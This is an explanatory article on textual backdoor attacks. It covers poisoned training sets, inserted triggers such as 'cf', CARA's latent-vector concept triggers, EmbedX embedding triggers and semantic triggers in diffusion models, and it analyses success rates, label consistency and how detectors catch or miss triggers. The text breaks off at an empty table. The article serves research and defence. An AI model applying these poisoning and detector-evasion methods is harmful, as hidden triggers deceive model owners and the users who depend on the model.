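# Textual backdoor attacks that hide the trigger in a sentence's meaning, structure or style

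## What a textual backdoor is and how inserted triggers work

A textual backdoor is behaviour that an attacker trains into a language model and that appears only when the input contains a secret signal, called the trigger. On all other text the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. The earliest triggers were additions to a text, such as a nonsense word or a fixed sentence. From 2020 onwards, researchers also rewrote whole sentences so that a concept, a grammatical structure or a writing style served as the trigger.

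*You Are the Trigger* (2026) dates the first hidden Trojan in a neural network to work by Geigel in 2013, but most later research starts from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US street signs that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a special sticker on them. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a later move from simple misclassification to triggers that make large language models drop their safety restrictions or write vulnerable code. But the attacks that introduced textual triggers targeted classifiers, where the basic definitions are easiest to understand.

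### A poisoned training set

A text classifier assigns each text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an email. Developers usually build one by collecting texts that already have labels and running a training algorithm, which adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights, until its predictions match those labels as closely as possible. Any pattern that predicts the labels helps lower the error, even if it is unrelated to what the texts mean.

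Poisoning exploits this. The attacker takes a few negative reviews, adds the trigger to each, marks them positive and mixes them into the training data. Write f for the model that results (the victim model), x for a text whose correct label is y, t for the function that turns a text into its triggered version, and y* for the target label, the output the attacker wants. A working backdoor then meets two conditions:

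f(x) = y, for clean inputs

f(t(x)) = y*, for triggered inputs, whatever their correct label

The definition allows the function t to insert a word or rewrite the entire text. No real classifier meets the first condition on every input, so Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, instead ask that the victim model give the same answers on clean inputs as a clean model, one trained without the poisoned samples. The training procedure needs no special step. According to Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, most attacks minimise the usual prediction error on clean and poisoned samples together.

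### Three measures

Suppose a company trains a classifier on 10,000 film reviews, and an attacker has altered 100 of the negative ones. The poisoning rate is 1%. When the company tests the model on 1,000 untouched reviews, the model labels 840 correctly, a clean accuracy of 84%. A clean model might have labelled 845 correctly, so nobody notices the difference. The attacker then applies the trigger to 300 new negative reviews, and the model labels 285 of them positive, an attack success rate (ASR) of 95%. This last test leaves out positive reviews because the model would label most of them positive anyway.

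A clean model also mistakes some negative reviews for positive ones, and *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) argues that errors the trigger did not cause should not count towards a backdoor's strength. The poisoning rate depends on which total is used as the denominator. If the attacker adds 100 reviews to the original 10,000 instead of altering existing ones, the rate is 1% of the original set but 0.99% of the final training set.

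For large language models, the poisoning rate (the share of training data that is poisoned) can be misleading. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger string. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were too few. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens (words and word fragments) for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the number of poisoned samples mattered far more than their share. The triggers were inserted strings, so the result does not show how many samples are needed for a trigger made by rewriting the sentence.

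### Labels that fit and labels that do not

The attacker in the example relabelled negative reviews as positive. This is a dirty-label attack, and its weakness is that anyone who reads a poisoned review next to its label can see that the two disagree. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to reviews that are already positive and leaves the labels alone. The model can still learn to associate the trigger with the positive label, and the attacker later puts the trigger into negative reviews. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) count an attack as clean-label only if each altered example carries the label that a human labeller would give it.

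Clean-label attacks are harder than dirty-label ones because the praise in a positive review, for example, already accounts for its label, so the model can learn to predict the label without relying on the trigger. Such attacks typically need more poisoned samples, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The experiments in *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) used a poisoning rate of 0.3% for dirty-label attacks and 3% for clean-label ones.

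### Who can plant a backdoor

One way to plant a backdoor is to tamper with the training data. Developers of language models gather text from the public web, which outsiders can edit, and often buy more examples from contractors. Souly and colleagues consider both routes, but note that researchers have studied the practical feasibility of the contractor route less. The attacker in Dai and Chen's study can access only some of the training data, doesn't know the model's design, and can't influence the training process.

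A supplier of finished models has far more power, because it can change the data, the learning algorithm or the weights themselves. Gu and colleagues describe two versions of this attack. In one, a firm trains a network for the customer. In the other, the customer downloads a publisher's ready-made network and adapts it. The customer measures the model's accuracy on data she has kept back and rejects the model if its accuracy is too low. A backdoored model passes this test because her data do not contain the trigger.

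In either case, the attacker normally has to act twice, once before or during training and again when the model is in use, to get the trigger into its input. Vassilev and colleagues observe that no other attack in the literature requires control of both training and test data, although the attacker needs less control over the test data if the trigger occurs naturally in people's inputs.

A backdoor differs from an adversarial example in that it requires tampering before deployment. An adversarial example is an input that someone modifies so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. The attacker usually crafts the modification separately for each input. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in a non-malicious model, whereas an attacker adds a backdoor on purpose.

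Some adversarial attacks use the same added text for every input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short token sequences that push a model towards a chosen prediction when added to any input in a dataset. On SNLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs, one trigger cut accuracy on entailment examples from 89.94% to 0.55%. These are still adversarial attacks, although the word "trigger" is also used for backdoors. As Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) explain in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Wallace and colleagues look for a trigger without changing the model's weights, while a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger first and then changes the weights.

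### A fixed sentence in film reviews

Dai and Chen used 20,000 IMDB film reviews, half for training and half for testing, with equal numbers of positive and negative ones. Their classifier was an LSTM, a network that processes a text word by word and keeps a running state. Their trigger was a sentence that could occur in almost any review, "I watched this 3D movie", and they also tried two longer versions of it. They inserted the trigger at random positions in 50 to 500 negative training reviews and changed the labels to positive. They measured the attack's success on 300 reviews containing the trigger, averaging over five runs.

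| Trigger length | ASR at 0.5% poisoning | ASR at 1% | ASR at 2% | Clean accuracy at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 57.52% | 81.96% | 96.76% | 84.35% |
| 10 words | 72.59% | 90.29% | 98.15% | 84.01% |
| 15 words | 78.44% | 95.47% | 98.32% | 84.37% |

Poisoning percentages are shares of the 10,000 training reviews, so 1% means 100 poisoned samples. A clean model reached 84.50% accuracy, and a buyer who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor. Longer triggers worked better when there were few poisoned samples, but they also added more out-of-place text to each review.

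The random placement taught the model to respond to the sentence anywhere in a text, so that the attacker could later put it wherever it reads naturally. It also made some of the training data clumsy. In one of the printed samples, the remark about the 3D film interrupts a sentence about the actor Jet Li.

### Rare words in a pre-trained model

Kurita and colleagues studied attacks by a malicious model supplier. The victim downloads BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of general text, and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on her own task. Her data are clean, but the weights she downloaded contain a backdoor, which has to survive her fine-tuning.

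The triggers were the letter strings "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb", all uncommon in a large corpus of books. Rare strings help the attacker because a common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor in unrelated texts and expose it. Fine-tuning would also probably overwrite the meaning planted in a common word, while a word that hardly occurs in the victim's data keeps it.

The attacker looks for weights θ that minimise L(FT(θ)), where FT is the victim's fine-tuning and L is the error on triggered inputs, counting the target label as correct. Because the attacker cannot control FT, Kurita and colleagues added a penalty for weights at which learning the victim's task and learning the backdoor would require opposite changes. At such weights, each step of fine-tuning would undo some of the poisoning. They also set the trigger words' starting vector to the average of the vectors for words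 typical of the target label, such as words of praise.

On SST-2, a benchmark of sentences from film reviews, a single trigger word flipped 100% of negative sentences to positive. Accuracy on sentences without the trigger was 92.3%, against 92.9% for a clean model, which itself mislabelled 4.2% of the negative sentences. The method also reached 100% on a test of toxic language, but it flipped only 57.8% of spam emails, even with 30 trigger words in each. Kurita and colleagues conjecture that this is because spam contains such strong signals of its own. Success on SST-2 fell to 63.1% when the victim fine-tuned with a higher learning rate and smaller batches. All these figures are for an attacker who had the victim's fine-tuning dataset, which is realistic mainly when that dataset is public.

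The attack also flipped the label of every negative sentence when the triggers were the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, instead of meaningless letter strings.

### Why an inserted trigger shows

Both attacks insert the trigger at one spot in the text. A string like "cf" in the middle of a film review is very unlikely given the words before it, and deleting it restores the original sentence. Dai and Chen's trigger is good English, but it interrupts the surrounding text, or at least has little to do with it, and it recurs word for word in every poisoned review. Someone who compares the samples can find it even if no single review looks strange.

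Hou, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger*, argue that inserted words and sentences damage fluency so much that defenders can easily detect and delete them. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* reports that poisoned samples from two insertion attacks had more grammatical errors and higher perplexity than clean text. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and perplexity filters look for high values. This argument is weaker for a whole sentence that the attacker has carefully placed between two others. Kurita and colleagues exposed their own triggers without measuring fluency. They tested how often each word in the vocabulary flipped the model's prediction and plotted the result against the word's frequency. The triggers stood apart from other rare words on the film and toxicity data, but less clearly on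 the spam data, where the attack was weaker.

Inside a backdoored model, attention can also concentrate on the trigger. BERT has many attention heads, components that set how much each token contributes to the processing of the others. Lyu compared clean and backdoored BERT models and looked at the 1% of heads with the most concentrated attention. In the backdoored models, these heads gave the trigger an average weight of 0.890 and other tokens in the same texts 0.077. In clean models, the same trigger received 0.210.

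### Sentences as vectors

Neural networks compute with numbers, so a classifier has to turn a text into numbers before it can label it. Dai and Chen's LSTM represents each word as a vector, a list of 100 numbers. The network combines these vectors one word at a time, and its last state, also a vector, goes to a final layer that produces the label. Kurita and colleagues use the vector that BERT computes for a special marker at the start of each text. A vector that encodes a sentence in this way is called a latent representation because it exists only inside the network, between the text and the output.

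We can picture the model's internal representation of a review as a point in a space of many dimensions. Training arranges these points so that the final layer can separate positive reviews from negative ones. A successful inserted trigger moves a negative review's point to the positive side, however negative the other words are.

A network called a decoder can also do the reverse and generate a sentence from a vector. Altering the vector first produces a different sentence, and the change can affect every word.

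## Adding a concept to a sentence's latent vector

Chan, Tay and colleagues turned this idea into a backdoor attack in *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder* (2020). Their model, CARA, encodes a restaurant review as a vector, adds a vector that represents a concept such as "waitress", and decodes the result into a new review. Fendley and colleagues, who reviewed 65 papers on poisoning language models, count this attack among the first to use a concept as the trigger.

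When an attacker alters a sentence's vector, the decoder may turn the new vector into nonsense or into a sentence with a different sentiment, such as a complaint instead of praise. Most of CARA's design serves to prevent these two failures.

### Training CARA

CARA is a kind of autoencoder, in which an encoder network turns a sentence x into a latent vector z and a decoder network restores the sentence from z. Training adjusts both networks to lower the reconstruction loss:

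L_rec = E[−log p(x | z)]

Here p(x | z) is the probability that the decoder, starting from z, produces the original sentence, and E is the average over the training data. The loss would be zero if the decoder reproduced every sentence with certainty.

A low reconstruction loss does not guarantee sensible output for vectors that belong to no training sentence. An autoencoder can place its sentences at arbitrary points with nothing meaningful in between, and an attacker who moves a vector slightly may land in one of the gaps. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders*, the work that CARA extends, dealt with this by adding two more networks. A generator turns random noise into an artificial latent vector z̃, and a discriminator f assigns a score to any vector. The adversarial loss compares the average scores of real and artificial vectors:

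L_adv = E[f(z)] − E[f(z̃)]

Training the discriminator raises this difference, while training the encoder and the generator lowers it. The encoder and generator learn to remove any feature that separates the two groups of vectors, until both groups occupy the same region. The generator is a small network that maps similar noise to similar vectors, so the encoder's arrangement of sentences also becomes smoother.

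To test the smoothness, Zhao and colleagues swapped words in a sentence, encoded the scrambled version and measured how improbable the original sentence was under the decoder. After four swaps, the average negative log-probability was 7.47 for the smoothed autoencoder and 9.97 for an ordinary one (lower is better). Without any swaps, the ordinary autoencoder did better, with 1.06 against 2.19. Smoothing therefore makes the reconstruction of unscrambled sentences less accurate, and a sentence can change when the model encodes and decodes it even if nobody edits its vector.

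To control the sentiment, CARA has a separate decoder for each label. For reviews there are two, a positive and a negative one, and each learns only from sentences with its own label. But if z also contained the sentiment, a change to z could still alter it. A further network, the latent classifier, therefore learns to predict the label y from z, with the loss

L_class = E[−log p(y | z)]

Training the classifier lowers this loss, and training the encoder raises it. The encoder gradually removes from z whatever reveals the label, so the decoders must supply the sentiment. Zhao and colleagues had shown that this largely works. They encoded Yelp reviews of one sentiment and decoded them with the decoder for the other, which turned "great indoor mall" into "no smoking mall". An automatic classifier labeled 81.8% of the reviews as having switched sentiment, and human raters put the figure at 74%.

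Chan and colleagues also applied CARA to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Here CARA rewrites only the hypothesis. A second encoder turns the premise into a vector h, and the decoder and the latent classifier both receive z and h, so the losses use p(x | z, h) and p(y | z, h). There are three decoders, one for each possible answer, and each is a single-layer LSTM with 128 hidden units.

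### The injection formula

To poison a positive review, the attacker encodes it, alters its vector, decodes the altered vector with the positive decoder and adds the new text to the training data with the label "negative". This is a dirty-label attack, because the new text should still be positive. Human readers and a clean classifier mostly labelled it as positive. Once the victim model is in use, the attacker encodes, alters and decodes other positive reviews in the same way to make the model classify them as negative.

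The alteration itself is one line of arithmetic:

z' = (z + λδ) / ||z + λδ||

The trigger signature δ is a vector that is the same for every poisoned sentence, and the signature norm λ sets how strongly the attacker adds it. Both z and δ have length 1, and dividing by the length of the sum gives z' length 1 too.

λ determines how much of the original sentence survives. Suppose z and δ are orthogonal, meaning that their dot product is zero and their vectors indicate no relation between the sentence and the concept. The sum then has length √(1 + λ²). The cosine between z' and z, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones, is 1/√(1 + λ²), and the cosine between z' and δ is λ/√(1 + λ²). Adding the concept to two unrelated sentences, whose vectors are orthogonal to each other and to δ, raises the cosine between them from 0 to λ²/(1 + λ²).

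| Signature norm λ | Cosine with the original sentence | Cosine with the signature | Cosine between two unrelated sentences after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.447 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.447 | 0.894 | 0.800 |

Chan and colleagues used λ = 2 unless they state otherwise. At that strength, the new vector points much more towards the signature than towards the original sentence, even without assuming that the two are orthogonal. For any z, the point z + 2δ lies on a sphere of radius 1 around 2δ, so its direction from the origin is within 30 degrees of δ. The decoder has to write every poisoned sentence from such a vector.

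The decoder doesn't translate directions into words in proportion, so a cosine doesn't give the percentage of words kept. But the printed examples fit the geometry. "He was clever, funny and very engaging" became "This place is good Asian food", and a sentence in praise of fajitas and shrimp became "Food is good Thai fare". Both outputs are still praise because the positive decoder supplies it, but they no longer mention the funny man or the fajitas. The output keeps more of the original when the sentence was already close to the concept, as when "Staff is great!" became "Our waitress was so very good!"

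### A signature from a word

For the Yelp reviews, the attacker picks a word, collects the N training sentences that contain it and averages their latent vectors:

δ = (1/N) Σ enc(x_i)

Chan and colleagues did this with 420 sentences containing "Asian" and 1,522 containing "waitress", a stand-in for the female gender. They wanted to show that an attacker could teach a classifier to treat praise as criticism whenever it concerned an ethnic group or women.

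Zhao and colleagues had earlier found some evidence that directions in such a latent space can correspond to single words. They added vectors meant to bring words such as "man", "dog" or "walking" into sentences, and counted a success if at least one of 100 decoded versions showed the intended change. By this lenient standard, the method worked for 70% to 92% of sentences, depending on the word.

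The average latent vector of sentences containing "Asian", however, captures more than that word. Yelp reviews share a good deal whatever they mention, and those that mention "Asian" are probably about food more often than about services such as haircuts. Zhao and colleagues describe an example from image generation in which researchers took the difference between the averages for pictures of men with and without glasses, which cancelled out what the two groups shared. CARA's signature is a single average with nothing subtracted, which may be why "Staff is helpful and accommodating" became "Easily the best Korean chain Asian food", a sentence that adds food as well as an ethnicity and no longer mentions the staff.

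### A signature without a concept

For natural language inference, Chan and colleagues wanted a general-purpose signature that did not depend on a chosen word. They looked for the unit vector farthest from the sentences of the target class:

δ* = argmax Σ ||z_i − δ||², with ||δ|| = 1

The sum runs over the latent vectors z_i of all training hypotheses with the target label. Because all these vectors have length 1 too, each term simplifies:

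||z_i − δ||² = ||z_i||² + ||δ||² − 2 z_i·δ = 2 − 2 z_i·δ

Write m for the average of the vectors z_i. The average squared distance is then 2 − 2 m·δ, which is largest when m·δ is as small as possible. Among vectors of length 1, that is the one pointing exactly away from m, provided m is not zero:

δ* = −m / ||m||

So the signature is minus the normalised class mean, −m/||m||, where m is the class mean. Chan and colleagues search for it with repeated gradient steps, starting from δ = 0 and rescaling δ to length 1 after each step, but the first step already finds it. A step of size μ moves δ to −μm, which rescales to −m/||m||, and later steps leave δ unchanged.

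This derivation doesn't involve a concept. The opposite of an average sentence is a well-defined direction, but it may not have a meaning that anyone can describe. It may also have little to do with the target class, because the latent classifier pushes label information out of z. If the classifier removed all of it, the sentences of all three classes would have the same mean, and the signature would point away from hypotheses in general, whichever label the attacker had chosen.

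The rewritten hypotheses have no obvious subject in common. In SNLI, whose sentence pairs describe everyday scenes, "The dog is sleeping in his bed" became "The dog is sleeping in the bed after her owner's lap". In MNLI, which covers more varied text, "It doesn't take much planning" became "You didn't have any time done and there's no way to do". Nine of the ten rewritten hypotheses printed in the paper are longer than the originals, so a victim model might be responding partly to length or rambling syntax, though ten examples are too few to establish this.

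### Attack success

Chan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and two similar pre-trained models, RoBERTa and XLNet, on poisoned data. On Yelp, all three were vulnerable to both signatures with as little as 1% of the samples poisoned. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed close to that of a clean model.

The attack failed at poisoning rates below about 0.2% for "Asian" and 0.05% for "waitress". Below these thresholds, the models classified fewer than 10% of the triggered positive reviews as negative, about as many as a clean model did. At the thresholds, BERT was more susceptible than the other two models. The paper attributes the lower threshold for "waitress" to the larger number of sentences used for that signature, from which CARA could learn the concept better.

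These percentages are ambiguous because the paper defines the poisoning rate in two ways. When it describes the method, the rate is a share of the training samples in the class that the attacker alters, but elsewhere it is a share of the whole training set. If the classes are equally large, 1% of the positive reviews is 0.5% of all reviews, and 1% of the entailment examples is a third of a percent of all sentence pairs.

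On SNLI and MNLI, the attacker made either entailment pairs look like contradictions or the reverse. The success rates with 5% of samples poisoned were as follows.

| Dataset | Target label | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Contradiction | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| MNLI | Entailment | 98.9% | 100% | 100% |
| SNLI | Contradiction | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| SNLI | Entailment | 98.7% | 99.9% | 100% |

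With 10% poisoned samples, every attack success rate was 99.4% or higher, which is too close to the maximum to show which model resists the attack better. The larger versions of the three models were no safer than the smaller ones. The contradiction figures for SNLI are harder to interpret because clean models already gave that label to about half of the rewritten pairs. For BERT, the paper reports success above 80% with 1% poisoned data.

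A higher signature norm made the attack stronger. Since the quirks of CARA's decoders are present at any value of λ, this suggests that the victim models learned the signature and did not rely only on those quirks. The attacker faces a trade-off, because the settings that work best with few poisoned samples also erase most of the original review.

### The word "waitress" comes back

Chan and colleagues present CARA as an alternative to inserting a fixed string. Its decoder writes the whole sentence anew, but the output often contains the word that the attacker used to build the signature.

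The paper notes this for "waitress", and its printed examples confirm it. Twelve of the 15 reviews rewritten with that signature contain the word, one of them twice. The other three are "Extremely attentive", "Extremely impressed!" and a garbled sentence that ends in "her staff". A victim model could learn most of this backdoor by associating a single word with the negative label, much as it would with an inserted trigger. That would also help explain why so few poisoned samples were enough.

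The "Asian" signature uses a wider range of words. Eight of its 15 printed examples contain "Asian", and four others mention Thai, Chinese or Japanese food. The remaining three, including "The menu selection is spicy and yummy", name no cuisine. Searching the training data for "Asian" would miss nearly half of these samples. But the sentences resemble each other in other ways, and five of the 15 begin with "This place".

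None of the reported experiments measures the effect of the word "waitress" separately from the rest of the rewritten sentence. A simple test would be to add the word to otherwise unchanged positive reviews and count how many a poisoned model labels negative. If nearly all were labeled negative, changing the latent vector would just be a complicated way to insert a keyword, but if few were, the victim model must have learned something about the sentence as a whole.

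A recurring "waitress" would still be harder to spot than Kurita and colleagues' "cf", because it is an ordinary word in restaurant reviews and the decoder places it grammatically. The 1,522 original reviews that mention a waitress keep their correct labels unless the attacker alters them, which gives the victim model some evidence that the word alone doesn't indicate a bad review.

### The attacker's vectors and the victim's

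In CARA, the signature δ is a direction in the latent space of the attacker's encoder, and the victim model receives only the decoded text. BERT splits the rewritten review into its own tokens and computes its own vectors, in which δ has no special role. The backdoor therefore works only if the decoder turns δ into a regularity in the wording that the victim model can learn, such as a frequent word, a topic or a clumsy construction. This is a limitation, but it also means that the attacker needs no knowledge of the victim model. The same kind of poisoned text worked against all three victim models.

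*EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) places the trigger vector inside the victim model itself. It assumes a malicious supplier who controls all of a large language model's training and then publishes the model. The trigger is a vector in the model's embedding layer, the table that gives each token its starting vector. The supplier searches for a vector that pushes the model towards the desired output, trains the model to respond to it, and then adjusts the table so that the entries for certain tokens lie close to that vector. Kurita and colleagues had also tampered with the starting vectors of their trigger words, but in *EmbedX* many different words can activate the same backdoor.

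The advantage for the supplier is being able to change the trigger quickly. When Yan and colleagues switched the trigger from "mn" to "gogle" in BLOOM-7B, the change took 0.55 seconds, while a conventional insertion attack needed 428 seconds of retraining. They tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four classification tasks, and the attack succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs in each case. On a dataset of emotional messages, poisoning 1% of all training samples gave a success rate above 90%, and 3% gave 100%. Words from six languages could activate the same backdoor, with an average success rate of 99.25%.

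EmbedX uses a hidden vector, but a person using the backdoor still types a particular word into the input. The trigger is therefore an inserted token, and *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) groups EmbedX with other inserted-token attacks, which it calls "syntactic". The visible word can make the attack detectable. A filter that deletes words whose removal makes a text more fluent caught 73.7% of the triggers on the emotion dataset, where they were odd strings and rare words such as "t3st", "facbok" and "quixotic", but it also raised false alarms on 19.4% of inputs. It caught only 18.2% when the triggers were common words in a set of general instructions.

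A trigger can also be a region of meaning inside the victim model. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, planted a backdoor in two versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts. The trigger is a complete scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, however the user words it. Stable Diffusion turns a prompt into vectors and passes them through learned matrices to the part of the network that draws the image. The attackers changed those matrices so that 11 paraphrases of the scene had the same effect as a different prompt they chose. The backdoor then worked on all 100 new paraphrases written by GPT-5.

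The boundary of a trigger region is hard to control. When the attackers trained only on the paraphrases, fragments of the scene set off the backdoor in 77.78% of cases on one version of Stable Diffusion and 80.85% on the other. Additional training on fragments reduced these rates to 3.04% and 5.72%. But in a separate test, prompts that left out only the setting still set off the backdoor in 17.8% and 30.0% of cases, and prompts that left out only the animal did so in 7.0% and 37.8%.

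Chen and colleagues also report that four detectors flagged only 2% to 25.8% of the triggered prompts. The semantic trigger only partly explains these low rates. In the main experiment, the hidden output showed several related objects. When it showed a single object instead, two of the four detectors, which look for unusually uniform attention patterns, caught 100% and 98% of the triggered prompts, even though the trigger was still a scene described in varying words.

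This attack requires access to the model's weights, whereas CARA requires only a way to get text into a training set. But unlike CARA, it doesn't require the attacker to generate sentences from vectors, because users write the prompts.

### Few later attacks decode a vector into text

Before CARA, researchers had used the same type of autoencoder to attack models without backdoors. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) altered each input's latent vector separately to find sentences that a classifier gets wrong. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) searched the latent space for a fluent phrase that the attacker then attached to other texts. This makes the phrase more natural, but it is still an addition to the text.

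Few textual backdoors since CARA have worked by altering a sentence's vector and decoding it. Fendley and colleagues describe a shift towards triggers made from sentence structure, style and synonyms. One likely reason is that better ways to rewrite text became available. In 2020, Chan and colleagues argued that language models such as GPT-2 wrote high-quality text but lacked a latent space in which an attacker could easily embed a signature. In 2023, *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* used a black-box language model to rewrite text without needing access to the model's vectors.

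The most similar recent attack is on networks of documents. *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that label a scientific paper from its text and citation links. A small neural network computes a vector for each paper it poisons, taking into account the papers linked to it, and a ready-made decoder turns the vector into text that either replaces the original or follows it. Each paper gets its own vector, so there is no fixed signature like δ. Training balances giving poisoned papers the target label, labelling the others correctly, and keeping the new text similar to the old.

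Luo and colleagues compared three ways of converting between text and vectors on Cora, a network of 2,708 papers. They poisoned 1% of the unlabeled training papers and gave those papers the target label.

| Text model | ASR, text replaced | Perplexity, text replaced | ASR, text appended | Perplexity, text appended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 50.92% | 211.73 | 18.82% | 220.33 |
| GTR-T5 | 98.52% | 341.62 | 95.57% | 62.18 |
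| Sonar | 100.00% | 175.23 | 99.96% | 95.45 |

A bag of words only records which words occur in a text, while GTR-T5 and Sonar are neural networks. Both neural models made the attack far more successful, and Luo and colleagues conclude that better text models generally improve fluency too. Their results support this only when the generated text is appended to the original. When it replaces the original, GTR-T5's text has the highest perplexity of the three, so it is the least fluent. Even Sonar's text is much less fluent as a replacement than when appended, because the appended version keeps the original words.

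The attacker and victim in these experiments also share a text model, Sonar, whereas CARA's victims had no such connection to the attacker's encoder. The attacker decodes a Sonar vector into text, and the victim's classifier uses Sonar to turn that text back into a vector. The attack transferred well to five different network designs, with success rates of 98.89% to 99.62% for replaced text on a larger citation network, but all of these tests used the same text model.

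## What it means for a poisoned sentence to keep its label

Researchers who write that a rewritten sentence "keeps its label" may mean that it still deserves the original's label, as when a favourable review stays favourable. They may instead mean that it keeps the original's meaning, which is stricter, because two favourable reviews can praise different things. Or they may mean that the label stored with it in the training data is correct. A sentence that keeps its meaning normally deserves the same label, but otherwise none of these properties guarantees another.

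CARA can preserve a sentence's sentiment while changing its content. When Chan and colleagues turned praise of fajitas and shrimp into "Food is good Thai fare", the review stayed positive but now praised a cuisine the customer had never mentioned. In a poisoned training set, the attacker would store such a sentence with the false label "negative".

The label is deliberately false, which requires the rewritten sentence to remain praise. If the rewriting had produced a complaint, "negative" would be correct, and the victim model could learn the label from the complaint without the trigger. A dirty-label attacker therefore needs the rewritten sentence to fit its original label so that the stored label is wrong, while a clean-label attacker usually needs the same thing so that the stored label is right. Neither needs to preserve the sentence's full meaning, and Chan and colleagues do not include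 this among their three aims for CARA, which are to keep the original label, produce natural-looking text and control how strongly the concept appears.

### How well CARA's reviews keep their sentiment

To test the first aim, Chan and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on clean Yelp reviews and ran it on the rewritten ones. The classifier labelled 98.2% of the original test reviews correctly.

| Signature norm λ | Accuracy, "Asian" signature | Accuracy, "waitress" signature |
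|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| 1 | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| 1.5 | 94.2% | 95.6% |
| 2 | 91.9% | 95.6% |

Most rewritten reviews kept their sentiment. With the "Asian" signature, the classifier's accuracy fell steadily as the concept grew stronger. At λ = 2, the paper's usual setting, the classifier disagreed with the original label on 8.1% of the rewritten reviews, compared with 1.8% of the originals.

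Five people also judged 100 reviews of each kind by majority vote. They called 98% of the originals positive, 98% of the "Asian" reviews, 100% of the "waitress" reviews and 99% of reviews whose words the researchers had shuffled at random. Readers can evidently recognise praise in these short texts from words such as "good" and "great", even when the sentence no longer makes sense, so the high scores are no evidence that the meaning survived.

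The same readers found a reference to something Asian in 56% of the "Asian" reviews and 11% of the originals, and a reference to women in 86% of the "waitress" reviews and 2% of the originals. So the attack changed what many of the reviews were about, as intended, but Chan and colleagues did not measure how much of the original content remained.

### Labels that depend on another sentence

Keeping the label is harder in natural language inference because the label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise. A restaurant review can switch from fajitas to Thai food and stay positive, but a hypothesis whose content changes may no longer follow from its premise. In one SNLI example, the premise describes two dogs biting another dog in a field, and it entails the hypothesis "Dogs attacking another dog". CARA rewrote the hypothesis as "Dogs pull a dog while another person is running".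 The premise mentions no person, so it no longer entails the hypothesis.

Contradiction labels survive rewriting more easily than entailment labels. Entailment requires the premise to support everything in the hypothesis, so a single invented detail can invalidate it, while one conflict is enough for a contradiction. Another premise describes a wet dog swimming towards the camera. In the rewritten hypothesis, the dog sleeps "in the bed after her owner's lap", which is clumsy but still incompatible with swimming.

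The results for clean BERT models fit this explanation. On SNLI, BERT labelled 54.5% of the rewritten entailment pairs as contradictions, but only 0.03% of the rewritten contradiction pairs as entailment. On MNLI, the figures were 20.8% and 0.5%. Going by BERT's predictions, at most 45.5% of the SNLI entailment pairs kept their label, and fewer if BERT labelled some of them neutral. When an attacker relabels a rewritten entailment pair as a contradiction, the label meant to be false may therefore be correct.

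Some rewritten hypotheses barely make enough sense to have a label. One from MNLI begins "The other man of the men for women's wife". Chan and colleagues collected human label judgements only for Yelp, so the classifier's predictions are the main evidence on whether MNLI hypotheses keep their labels.

### An unchanged label can be wrong

CARA's attacker changes labels, but an attacker who keeps them may still end up with false ones if the rewriting alters the sentiment. Whether this counts as a clean-label attack depends on the definition. Lyu calls an attack clean-label if each poisoned sample keeps the label of the original sample. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019), a study of image classifiers, instead requires every poisoned sample to look correctly labelled to a human.

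The definitions agree for a small sticker on a photograph but can conflict for a rewritten sentence. If rewriting turns a positive review into a complaint but the label stays "positive", the attack is clean-label by Lyu's definition but fails Turner and colleagues' test. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite film reviews in a chosen style and make them mildly positive, even if the originals were negative. When the original was negative, the stored label "positive" fits the new text but differs from the original label, so the attack passes Turner and colleagues' test but is not clean-label by Lyu's definition.

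You and Lowd (2025), in *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, measured how often human readers agreed with the stored labels. They took ten positive and ten negative samples from each of ten attacks on SST-2, added 20 clean samples, and mixed all 220 together. Seven students, all native English speakers, marked each text as positive, negative or unclear. Label consistency is the share of texts whose label matched the majority's answer.

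| Text | Label consistency |
|---|---|
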